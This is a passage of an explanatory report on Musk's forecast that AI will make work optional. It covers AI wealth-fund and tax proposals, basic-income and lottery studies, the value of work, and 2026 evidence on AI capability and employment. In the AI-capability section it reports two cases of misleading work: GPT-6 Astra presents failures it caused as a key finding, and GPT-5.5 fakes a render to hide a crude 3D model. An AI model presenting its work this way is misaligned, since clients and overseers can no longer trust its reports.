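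Supporting 20 million people at $30,000 a year would cost $600 billion. A 3% tax on AI companies' revenue would cover that only if they took in $20 trillion a year, so the capital gains tax would have to raise most of the money for a long time. But investors can delay that tax by not selling. Musk gained $180 billion on 12 June and sold no shares to pay tax on it. Under current law, if he keeps the shares until he dies, his heirs can sell them without paying income tax on the gain, though his estate may owe estate tax.

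Sam Altman of OpenAI used to favour basic income, and backed a study in which low-income Americans received $1,000 payments. He now thinks cash alone isn't enough and prefers what he calls "collective ownership". One form is "universal basic compute", in which everyone gets a share of computing power to use or sell. If each person received ten million tokens a day and could sell them all at $2.50 per million, they would make about $9,100 a year. After another 75% fall in price they would make about $2,300, and their rent might not have fallen at all. If hundreds of millions of people sold their spare tokens, the price would fall further. Compute would be useful to someone running a business, but selling it would be an unreliable source of income.

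His other proposal is a public wealth fund, which would own shares in AI companies on behalf of citizens. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed such funds. An advantage over a token tax is that if AI companies become enormously profitable, the fund's shares rise in value even if tokens get cheaper. If competition keeps profits low, the fund earns little, but customers benefit from lower prices.

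Musk himself has offered a very small version of this. In October he pledged one SpaceX share to each American child. Each share would be worth $150 at the price on the first day of trading. For about 73 million children, that comes to $11 billion, or 1% of his June fortune.

### Half the shares

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, would create the largest of the proposed funds. It is based on a plan by two law professors, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*. AI companies would pay a one-off tax in new shares instead of cash. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 and give them to the fund, which would then own half the company. Someone who had owned 10% would then own 5%. The tax would cover companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI, data centres,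 AI chips or advanced robots, which would include Optimus if Tesla sells it in large numbers.

If people own AI companies in the same proportions as the rest of the stock market, and the fund benefits everyone equally, the change in ownership would be very large.

| | Share of AI companies today | Share after the tax, counting the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthiest 10% | 87% | 48.5% |
| Next 40% | 12% | 26% |
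| Bottom 50% | 1% | 25.5% |

Each year the government could spend up to 5% of the fund's value on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. If AI companies were worth $4 trillion in total, the fund would hold $2 trillion and could pay out $100 billion, or about $290 a person. To pay everyone $12,000 a year, the fund would need about $82 trillion, so the companies would have to be worth more than five times America's annual output. The fund would also need cash to make the payments. Sanders wants to avoid forcing it to sell its shares, but companies that lose money rarely pay dividends.

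Alaska has the best-known fund of this kind in the United States. It invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays every resident a yearly dividend, which was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Alaskans can't plan to live on a dividend that varies this much, and the state's politicians argue every year about how much to pay out and how much to spend on public services.

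A tax of half the company would also affect new investment. Investors in existing companies have already spent their money, so a tax that happened only once wouldn't change what they did. But anyone starting an AI company afterwards would know that the government would take half of it once sales passed $200 million. They could keep sales below that, or start the company in another country.

The fund would also give the government half the votes. Seven commissioners would use them to promote worker welfare, public safety and fair competition along with sound finances, and the directors they chose could put those goals ahead of profit. The government would then regulate companies whose share price determined how much it could pay out to voters. Irwin and colleagues have a similar worry about any state that depends on AI revenue. Governments that earn their money from oil don't depend on their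 citizens' work, and may be less responsive to what their citizens want. Irwin and colleagues overstate the comparison by saying that most people in Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty, and Norway has both a large oil income and a responsive government. But Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil, which is a reason to settle the rules for AI revenue before it arrives.

### Cuban's defence of the stock market

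Mark Cuban joined the argument on 13 June, the day after the share sale, by replying to a sarcastic post about a system that produces a trillionaire while others go without health care. He wrote that people almost always get "insanely rich" because of the stock market. About 150 million Americans own shares, often through retirement plans, and in his view they made Musk rich by betting that Musk's companies would make them wealthier too. He warned that if they all sold to bring the billionaires down, they would wipe out their own savings and cause "the worst depression we have ever seen".

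Cuban is right about a mass sale, but hardly anyone has proposed one. Warren's wealth tax would require Musk to pay about 3% of his fortune a year, and Sanders's tax wouldn't require anyone to sell shares. Cuban's argument is stronger against Sanders's tax in another way, because the tax would dilute the stake of a nurse with SpaceX shares in her retirement plan by the same percentage as Musk's. She would get something back through the fund, and if she owned less than the average American she would come out ahead. Cuban also acknowledged that ownership is very unequal. His own plan for companies to give stock to all their workers would spread it more widely, though only among people who have jobs.

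### Bills in Congress

Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies, though campaign groups commissioned much of the polling on this subject. Congress has done little about such taxes. Sanders introduced his bill, S. 4825, on 18 June, and the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee. FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) lists no later action. Casar's bill, H.R. 10044, went to two House committees in August and has had no recorded vote.

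Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, published two drafts on 23 October. One would tax data centre operators and end several of their tax breaks, including the immediate deduction for equipment. The other would extend unemployment insurance to more people, including gig workers, and pay "transition wages" to people who retrain after losing their jobs to AI, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Warren and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, co-sponsor the second.

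The bills Osmonbekov describes that have sponsors from both parties would track layoffs caused by AI, study retraining, or give companies a tax credit of up to $2,500 a year for each employee they train to use AI. None of them would tax an AI company, and they offer little evidence for Polcz and Bearer-Friend's claim that public ownership of AI now has "bipartisan consensus".

Ioana Marinescu, the economist who doubts Musk's dates, thinks such taxes will be harder to pass once it is clear who has gained. She told Rogelberg she worries that the winners will then ask, "why do we have to pay for all these people's problems?" For now, software engineers and people who invest in AI companies don't know whether they will be among the losers, so they might agree to a tax as a kind of insurance. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

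## July 2026: whether people would stop working, and what they would lose

On 2 July 2026 Musk repeated his prediction, writing "Work will be optional" in a reply to Chamath Palihapitiya, the investor who co-hosts the *All-In* podcast. Some people replied that they would be miserable without a job. Three days earlier, Pathless Path's *The Job-Shaped Reality Distortion Field* (2026) had called people's love of work the biggest thing missing from the debate about AI and employment.

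Palihapitiya doubts people will ever face that choice. The week before, he told Axios (2026) that AI and robots won't wipe out work, even for plumbers, because new technology changes what people do without making them irrelevant.

If robots do the same work more cheaply, people who love their jobs may be able to continue only without a wage, like Musk's gardener, even though Musk's reply, taken literally, implies that they could keep their jobs. So it matters how many people would quit if they could afford to, and what the rest would lose if their jobs disappeared anyway.

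### A thousand dollars a month for three years

OpenResearch, a research organisation, ran the best American experiment on whether people would stop working, with funding partly from Sam Altman. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, studied 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Illinois and Texas, with an average household income of about $29,900. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 of them received $1,000 a month and the other 2,000, the control group, received $50 a month. The researchers picked the 1,000 at random, so later differences between the groups were probably due to the money.

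The recipients worked a little less. The share with a job was 4.1 percentage points lower than in the control group, where it was 63%. That estimate combines surveys, which showed a 2.3-point drop, with employers' reports to the state, which showed a 6.6-point drop but miss some contract and gig work. Recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the control group, which worked 30, and their partners cut back by roughly as much. For each dollar they received, households earned about 28 cents less. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure, and the researchers found no improvement in the quality of their jobs.

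Some recipients differed a lot from the average. OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, an earlier analysis of the same experiment, reported that single parents who received the money worked 2.8 fewer hours a week than single parents in the control group, while other recipients showed no statistically significant change. Some recipients used the money to change jobs. One, Lisa, told OpenResearch that it let her take a pay cut for a job with better prospects. On average, recipients also came to value work slightly more, by 2% on an index of survey answers.

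These numbers can't be applied directly to Musk's future, because the effect on working hours is unlikely to grow in proportion to the payment. If every extra $950 a month always cut the average working week by 1.3 hours, the payment would have to reach about $22,000 a month before the average recipient stopped working. Someone who gets $1,000 a month usually still needs a wage to pay the rent, so she might drop a shift or take longer to find her next job. With $5,000 a month she could quit. She would also have to plan for the end of the payments, since an employer may not want her back after a three-year break. Recipients did more to look for work in the final year.

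Other experiments don't settle the matter. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) reviewed 122 American pilots that began between 2017 and 2025. Thirty of them assigned participants at random and published results on employment, with effects ranging from a fall of 19 percentage points to a rise of 20. Much of that range is probably noise, because half of the thirty pilots paid 151 people or fewer, and on average 37% of participants dropped out of the research. The average effect was a rise of 0.8 points, but in the four largest pilots it was a fall of 3.2, close to the OpenResearch result. All the pilots were temporary, and even the best took place during the pandemic or soon after it.

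### Lottery winners

A lottery prize is a better test of a lasting income, because the winner can spread it over a lifetime. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used tax records to follow 90,731 working-age Americans who had won at least $30,000. The study compared winners with people who won in later years, since both groups play the lottery and had similar earnings beforehand.

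Winners' wages fell by about 10% in the first year and did not recover over the next four. Each extra $100,000 in prize money reduced the chance that a winner had a job by 3.7 percentage points. When the researchers converted the prizes into a yearly income, each extra dollar reduced household earnings by about 50 cents. That is well above the 28 cents in the OpenResearch experiment, though the 28-cent figure assumes people spent the money as it arrived.

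The poorest quarter of winners cut their earnings by 31 cents per dollar and the richest quarter by 67 cents. But winning $100,000 made the poorest winners more than twice as likely as the richest to stop working. A well-paid consultant can often turn down a few projects, while a shop assistant whose employer sets the hours may have to either keep the same hours or quit.

If people cut their earnings by 50 cents for each dollar they receive, a universal high income of $50,000 would lead someone who makes $60,000 to earn $25,000 less, while still doing more than half their old work. But this extrapolates far beyond the evidence, since the median prize was worth only about $1,900 a year.

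Swedish lottery winners reacted less. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues studied about 200,000 lottery players, comparing people who had the same chance of winning a given amount. A prize of one million kronor, about $140,000, lowered yearly earnings by 11,000 kronor, or 5.5% of the average, and the effect lasted more than ten years. Most of the drop came from people working fewer hours.

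One of the Swedish lotteries paid winners between 10,000 and 50,000 kronor a month, roughly $1,400 to $7,000, for 10 to 50 years, which is close to what one person would get from a universal high income. Golosov and colleagues point out that winners paid in instalments changed their earnings about as much as those paid a lump sum. This is some of the best evidence that a reliable monthly income doesn't make most people stop working, at least while their neighbours still have jobs.

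### Alaska's dividend

Alaska comes closer to a universal payment, because every resident has been eligible for a yearly dividend since 1982. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared the state with a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble Alaska before the payments began. The dividend had no effect on the share of people with a job. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%.

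Jones and Marinescu think the dividend both discourages work and creates jobs. People spend it in shops and restaurants, which then need more staff. Industries that sell to local customers did better than those that sell elsewhere. In Musk's future, a busy restaurant might buy another robot instead of hiring, so the extra spending would do less to keep people employed.

The Alaskan dividend is also too small to live on, so it mostly tests whether a modest bonus makes people work less, and apparently it doesn't.

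In all of these studies, most other people were still working, which makes free time less enjoyable. In *Time as a Network Good* (2014), the sociologists Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim found that unemployed Americans' mood improved at weekends almost as much as that of people with jobs. The weekend didn't change the unemployed people's own schedules, but their friends and families were free. If everyone could take Tuesday off, a free Tuesday would be more enjoyable, and more people would probably want one. The cash and lottery studies may therefore understate how many people would stop working if a whole country could afford to.

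### What a job gives people besides pay

The Austrian psychologist Marie Jahoda gave the most influential account of what people get from a job other than money. In the early 1930s she and her colleagues studied Marienthal, a village near Vienna where the textile factory had closed and most families had lost their income. The villagers had far more time to read, but they borrowed about half as many library books as before. Many men stopped wearing watches and had trouble saying what they had done all day.

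Jahoda later argued that employment provides five things besides a wage. It structures the day, brings people into contact with others outside their family, and involves them in a purpose larger than their own. It also gives them a status, so they can say what they do when asked, and keeps them active even when they would rather stay in bed. People can get each of these elsewhere. A choir, for example, has rehearsals and a common purpose. But someone has to found the choir and keep turning up, whereas a job provides all five, and people would take it for the money anyway.

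That explains why even a dull job can be good for people, and why those who answered Musk expected to be miserable. Some psychologists think Jahoda underestimated the importance of money, though. David Fryer argued that unemployment hurts people mainly because poverty and insecurity keep them from planning their lives. The Marienthal study can't settle this because the families there lost their wages and their work at the same time. A universal high income would replace the wages, so its effect on well-being would depend heavily on how much of the harm comes from losing the job itself.

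### Unemployment and retirement

Lost income seems to account for only a small part of the harm of unemployment. In a 1998 study of West German men, the economists Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann found that being unemployed reduced life satisfaction far more than the drop in income could explain.

Retired people are a counterexample, because they have no job either and are mostly content. In *Changing Identity: Retiring from Unemployment* (2014), the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed Germans who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement. Their daily routine hardly changed, yet their life satisfaction rose markedly. Life satisfaction stayed about the same for people who retired from a job.

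The most likely explanation is that nobody expects a pensioner to look for work. An unemployed man of 62 is failing in his own eyes and his neighbours' until he turns 65 and counts as retired. The economist Andrew Clark found a similar effect of social norms in Britain, where unemployment hurt men less if many others in their region, or their own partners, were also out of work. Of the items on Jahoda's list, status may matter more than structure or activity.

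This is encouraging for Musk. If machines did most of the work and everyone had a good income, being out of work would carry little shame, and people might feel more like pensioners than like the unemployed villagers of Marienthal.

But pensioners have usually worked for decades and feel they have earned their rest. A 22-year-old who has never had a job, and never expects one, has no such record to look back on. The transition could also be worse than what comes after it. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a July 2026 talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen described strong AI as a continuum rather than a discrete point. If jobs disappear gradually, some people will be out of work for years while most of their neighbours still have jobs, and Clark's results suggest that this is when unemployment hurts most.

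Recipients in the OpenResearch experiment had more money and leisure and reported higher well-being in the first year, but the gain in well-being had mostly gone by the second. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that people got used to the money, though they also cite research on Swedish lottery winners who stayed more satisfied with their lives. That may be because the winners could keep their money, while the experiment's payments were temporary.

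### Friends from work

The economist Anton Korinek worries most about relationships. He told Fortune that research such as Harvard's long-running study shows that people get satisfaction from meaningful relationships, and that most of these now come from work.

The Harvard Study of Adult Development began in 1938 with 268 male students, and researchers later combined it with a study of 456 boys from poor parts of Boston. They have followed many of the men into old age. Robert Waldinger, who directs the study, reports that the men who were most satisfied with their relationships at 50 were the healthiest at 80, and that this satisfaction predicted their health better than their cholesterol did. The finding doesn't prove that good relationships caused good health, since healthy, cheerful people may find it easier to stay married and keep friends.

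So the Harvard study supports Korinek's first claim. His second claim doesn't come from the study, and "most" is probably too strong, because the relationships that mattered in the study included marriages, families and old friends. But work is an important source of friends. In a 2021 survey by the Survey Center on American Life, 54% of Americans who had close friends said they had met one through their own job or their spouse's, more than said they had met one in any other way.

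Waldinger also says that the men who were happiest in retirement had made an effort to replace their workmates with new friends. A shy person might not manage that without an office to go to. The OpenResearch recipients, who filled in time diaries on their phones, spent about as much time with friends and family as the control group did. The clearest change was that they spent less time with their boss, and even that could have been chance.

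### Danaher's case against work

Musk has said more about how machines could replace work than about what people would do afterwards. In a podcast transcript on PolitiQuote, an interviewer asks him how people would use their free time. He answers, "People will be able to do whatever they want," and adds that he is predicting this future, not wishing for it.

In Paris in 2024 he had gone a little further, asking whether life has meaning if computers and robots can do everything better than you. He suggested that people might still have a role because "we may give AI meaning", but he didn't explain how. Perhaps he meant that machines have no wants of their own, so people would have to supply the goals. That might be a role for humanity as a whole, but it would give each person little to do, because if a billion people all want better medicine, they don't each need to tell the machines.

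His question also assumes that an activity loses its point once a machine does it better, but chess suggests otherwise. Computers have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s, yet millions still play because they enjoy the struggle and care about beating one another.

The philosopher John Danaher develops this idea in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), and he welcomes the end of necessary work. He first argues that most work is bad for people and hard to fix from within. Employers control how workers spend their days, and sometimes what they say or wear. Pay is unequal and often insecure, and work spills into evenings and weekends. Workers who refuse these conditions can lose their jobs to others who accept them, so people put up with arrangements that hardly anyone would choose. People who say they love their jobs may only be making the best of having no alternative.

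Danaher admits that automation could also take away something valuable. People get satisfaction from achievements, which depend on a link between their own effort and some result in the world, and they would lose that link if AI found the cures and designed the bridges. He proposes that people turn to games, in the philosopher Bernard Suits's broad sense of "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Climbing a mountain on foot counts, for example, when the climber could take a helicopter. Danaher thinks a life of such pursuits, including sport, crafts and virtual worlds, could be very good. This is one answer to Keynes's worry that people wouldn't know what to do with so much leisure.

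In *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016), Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog argue that work lets people become excellent at something, contribute to society, belong to a community and gain recognition. A serious climber can find excellence, company and admiration on a mountain, but nobody else needs her to reach the top. A nurse who gets a frightened patient through the night has done something that matters to someone else. If robots did the nursing better, she could still do it as a hobby, but the patient would no longer depend on her.

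Danaher could answer that people need one another for more than skilled services. A child wants her own father at the school play, even if a robot could go in his place. Friends and parents would still have plenty to give, and more time to give it. This answer is good for people with close families, but weaker for someone who lives alone and feels useful mainly at work.

Danaher's argument is stronger against bad jobs than against jobs in general. A cleaner who could live well without a wage could refuse to work for a bullying manager, and employers who still wanted human cleaners would have to treat them better. Her other income would give her this freedom, whether or not machines had taken over all the cleaning. So Danaher's complaints about employers support Musk's prediction much more if "optional" means that people can afford to refuse a job than if it means that nobody is hiring.

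### What people say they want

The General Social Survey, a survey of American adults, has asked workers since the 1970s whether they would keep working if they had enough money to live comfortably for the rest of their lives. About seven in ten usually say they would. People may overestimate how industrious they are, but their answers broadly match the lottery studies, in which most winners kept their jobs.

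When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2017 to imagine that robots and computers could do many of the jobs people do now, 72% said they were worried and 33% said they were enthusiastic. Nearly two-thirds expected that people would have a hard time finding things to do with their lives, while 42% thought people could concentrate on what really matters to them. Younger Americans seem no more hopeful. In a Harvard poll of 18- to 29-year-olds in late 2025, 41% thought AI would make work less meaningful, and 14% thought it would make work more meaningful.

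Part of the difference comes from what the pollsters asked. The General Social Survey asks people to imagine having a comfortable income and still being able to keep their jobs, which is how Musk presents optional work. Pew described machines that could take people's jobs and didn't promise them an income. Many of the people who told Pew they were worried might accept Musk's version if they believed they would get the income.

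## Autumn 2026: what AI can do and what has happened to jobs

At the White House on 29 September 2026, Musk promised better medical care for everyone. When a reporter objected that people without jobs wouldn't get it, Musk replied that "jobs have always changed" and that "being a computer used to be a job", according to a transcript that Sri (2026) posted on Substack. He didn't think anyone was "pining to go back", and he expected "an evolution of roles". He had also used the computer example on Diamandis's podcast in January.

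The history is right. Until about the 1950s, "computer" usually meant a person who did calculations. Dorothy Vaughan ran a group of women who did engineers' calculations by hand at the Langley laboratory in Hampton, Virginia, which later became part of NASA. When electronic computers arrived, she learned to program them and taught her staff to do the same.

But Vaughan could change roles because the machines did only the arithmetic, and people still had to write the programs. Musk predicts that machines will take over the new roles too. Fore reports that in the interview with China Media Group, which came out three days before the White House event, Musk said robots could look after children, teach, and care for elderly parents. These are among the jobs a displaced bank clerk is most likely to move into.

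The example of the human computers describes at most the transition to optional work, because they lost one job, found another and still needed a wage. If roles keep evolving this way, most people will still be working for a living in 2045. Musk could say that optional work comes later, but that wouldn't answer the reporter's question about people who lose their jobs in the meantime. Many Americans get health insurance through an employer, and 26.7 million were uninsured for all of last year, according to Stanciuc.

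### What AI can do at a computer

Musk told the G20 meeting that AI would handle nearly all digital tasks by the end of 2027. AI can already do a great deal of ordinary office work. GPT-6 Astra fills in online forms, updates customer records, organises calendars and tests websites, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer through its screen, and took about 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

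Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, before its release in November, the company's new model designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. In 30 hours it also rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 succeeded 49.1% of the time, ahead of its main rivals, on a test of whether a piece of code is good enough to add to a real software project.

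Yet these models still fail at work that a competent junior employee can do. The research group Epoch AI gave several of them tasks from its staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as it would an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for changes.

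The mistakes were often mistakes of judgement. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported tests of six models, including newer ones from both companies. None met the standard for employees.

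If a report meets 65% of the requirements, someone has to find what is wrong with it, and that takes much of the skill needed to write one. AI saves far more labour when nobody has to check its work. Epoch is at or near that point with basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually gets them right on the first try, so Epoch dropped them from the test and now partly automates them.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI can complete a whole freelance project well enough for a client to accept it. The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers, bought samples of their past work, and kept 240 projects after checking them. The projects include product designs, architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. They took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. The averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

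An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. Most similar tests use tasks that experts made up, and Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes the index as more realistic because its tasks come from real projects.

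In October 2025 the best agent automated six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. With only 240 projects, chance could move that figure by about six percentage points either way, but the increase is far too large to be luck. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks this score alone shows that the model can do work that AI previously couldn't.

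Better models explain only part of the increase, because the evaluators also gave them better tools. In the July tests, each agent had more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second AI program reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the agent revised it until the reviewer approved it or the money ran out. These changes make the scores harder to compare with those from 2025, but an employer would use the better tools too.

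Fable 5.2 still fails on almost three projects in five. When the index began, 45.6% of the failed projects were poor quality and 35.7% were incomplete or unusable, and some were both. By July, the problems had become subtler. Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring was much closer to professional work than earlier models' attempts, but a jeweller would have noticed that the prongs holding the stone were crude. GPT-5.5 had to make a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture of it. Its 3D model was a crude, untextured block, so it faked the picture with an image generator.

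A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for it. This is also why the index still needs human judges, since an AI that can't operate 3D software well can't inspect a 3D model well either. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%.

In this index, projects that take people longer are no harder for AI. The models took minutes to finish some digital art and programming projects that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe a piece of music or test a video game by playing it. So employers can't assume AI will take over the easy part of a job and leave the difficult part to people.

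Failures also affect whether trying AI saves money. In July the evaluators let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project and the other models up to $50. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, AI succeeds 41.3% of the time, and the client hires the freelancer when it fails. If each attempt costs $150, trying AI first costs $267 on average, more than hiring the freelancer straight away. At $50 an attempt the average is $167, but the saving disappears if checking the AI's work costs more than about $33. If AI succeeded 90% of the time at $50 an attempt, the average would be $70. Savings can therefore stay small for years while models improve, and then grow quickly.

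Companies don't always use the most capable model. Franzen reports that Anthropic recommends its cheaper Opus 5.5 for most office work. That model scores only about 21% on the index. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

The 41.3% automation rate applies to a selection of freelance projects, not to remote jobs as a whole. The index covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require physical work or dealing with other people, and those whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. A freelance project also comes with a written brief, whereas an office manager spends much of the week finding out what needs doing.

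### More code than software

AI has made one part of programmers' work much faster without raising their output as much. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to an MIT Sloan article of September 2026. Downloads didn't rise to match.

The bottleneck argument about the whole economy also applies to a software team. Suppose a team needs 100 hours to release a new version of an app. It spends 36 of them writing code and the other 64 deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it and getting approval. An increase of 180% means 2.8 times as much code per hour, so writing the code now takes about 13 hours. The whole release takes 77 hours, so the team can put out 30% more releases in the same time. Even if writing the code took no time, the team could increase its releases by only 56%.

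The calculation shows that the two findings are compatible, but the gap could have other explanations. Some of the extra code may be useful but never meant for release, such as a small program for one department's invoices. Some may also be padding, because an AI can easily write 300 lines where a good programmer would write 100.

The downloads suggest that demand is another limit. If developers release 30% more apps but people still want about the same number on their phones, most of the extra apps will get few users. Musk's forecast depends on what people get to consume, so downloads are a better measure for it than the amount of code, though still an imperfect one, since an app can improve without gaining users.

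### Jobs, young workers and call centres

Musk's prediction is about 2035 to 2045, so employment figures from 2026 cannot refute it. But he also said in January that AI could probably already do half or more of white-collar jobs. If he was right and employers acted on it quickly, office employment should already be falling fast. Physical jobs should have changed little, because so few humanoid robots do physical work.

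The United States still has about 160 million jobs, so mass replacement hasn't begun. Unemployment did rise, from 3.4% in April 2023 to 4.4% in September 2025. That is the direction Musk's forecast would suggest, but the rise was small and had ordinary causes as well. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates sharply in 2022 and 2023, and employers who had hired a great many people after the pandemic slowed down.

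In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale University reported that it had found no "discernible disruption" from AI in the mix of jobs Americans do in the 33 months after ChatGPT came out. It measured the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. If a town starts with 50 clerks and 50 nurses and ends up with 45 clerks and 55 nurses, the mix has changed by 5%. The American mix was changing slightly faster than it had when the internet spread, but the change had begun before ChatGPT. An update in early 2026 reached a similar conclusion.

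The method would miss some kinds of damage. The mix of occupations would stay the same if every occupation lost a tenth of its jobs, and an accountant whose software now does most of the work still counts as an accountant. More importantly, when the Budget Lab did this work, the best agents could complete only a few per cent of the Remote Labor Index projects. The finding is good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 to 2025 didn't transform employment, but we can't infer much from it about what Fable 5.2 will do.

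Young workers may be an exception. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analyzed payroll records covering millions of Americans. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older people in the same occupations mostly kept their jobs. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and largely absent where they use it to learn or check their work.

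This is what we would expect to see early on if Musk's forecast is right, because a company can stop hiring trainees without dismissing anyone, and trainees do more of the routine work that AI handles well. The two findings are also compatible. If young people in exposed jobs make up 2% of the workforce, a 13% fall in their employment lowers total employment by about a quarter of a percent, which is easy to miss in national figures.

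But technology companies had hired too many people in 2021 and began cutting back when interest rates rose, which usually affects new recruits first. A change in US tax law in 2022 also made software development more expensive. The Stanford economists found the same pattern after removing technology companies from the data. They also compared workers within the same company, to account for some companies having a bad year. These checks make AI a more likely cause, though part of the decline began before many employers were using it.

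Call centres are the clearest case, because AI can already answer a customer's question by text or voice. Revelio Labs, which collects workforce data, reported in October 2026 that call centre employment worldwide had grown for more than ten years to a peak in December 2023 and had since fallen by 5.3%. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots.

If AI can do half of white-collar work, a fall of 5.3% in almost three years is very small for one of the most exposed occupations. At that pace, about a third of the jobs would be gone by late 2045. The decline could speed up, since early chatbots often annoyed customers and today's are much better. Some of the decline may have nothing to do with AI, because banks and airlines had long been moving simple requests to websites and apps. Moving call centres abroad can't explain a fall in the worldwide total, but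 it may help to explain why the fall began in rich countries.

Revelio Labs also found that, in the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. This is an "evolution of roles" in Musk's sense, but it is worse for workers than the one he described at the White House. A call centre worker who takes a pay cut to become a sales assistant is further from being able to afford not to work.

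### Productivity and workers' share of income

If machines were starting to do a large part of the work, each hour of human labour should yield much more output. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year before. That was at the low end of the range for the past two years and close to the average since 1947. In March Musk predicted that the whole economy would grow tenfold in ten years. At 2.1% a year, output per hour would rise by about half by 2045 and take 111 years to grow tenfold.

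Productivity gains often lag behind a new technology. Factories gained little from electric motors at first, because owners put one large motor where the steam engine had been. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. A company that adopts AI agents also has to reorganise its work, and the hours staff spend on that produce nothing to sell. Official statistics also miss some benefits, such as free medical advice from a chatbot.

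The figure could also make AI look more useful than it is, because output per hour can rise when companies buy other equipment or when less productive businesses close. An annual rate of 2.1% is therefore compatible with a large AI effect that has yet to show up or with hardly any effect, but it does rule out the explosive growth having already started.

Workers' share of US income has fallen, as Musk's forecast implies it would. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US income in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported in December. The share for the whole year is on course to be below half for the first time since records began in 1929. It should keep falling if machines do the work and their owners receive the income.

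But labour's share was falling long before anyone used a language model. It was about 58% in 1970. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growing power of large companies, and they still disagree about how much each matters. Corporate profits can also rise because AI companies' spending on chips and data centres increases chip makers' income, without replacing any office workers. The measure also leaves out self-employed people's earnings, so labour's true share is somewhat higher.

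Each percentage point of national income is worth roughly $320 billion a year, or $2,000 for every job in the country. Losing one point is serious for workers, but it is still a small step towards an economy in which labour earns little of the income. At the average pace since 1970, labour's share would take nearly 200 years to fall to 20%. The proposals to tax AI or give people part of the companies would matter much sooner, because households that own no shares receive none of the profits.

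Of these figures, workers' falling share of income looks most like Musk's forecast, and productivity looks least like it. This combination is bad for people who live on wages, because they are getting a smaller share of an economy that isn't growing unusually fast, whereas a universal high income requires an enormous increase in output.

### Other forecasts and what they measure

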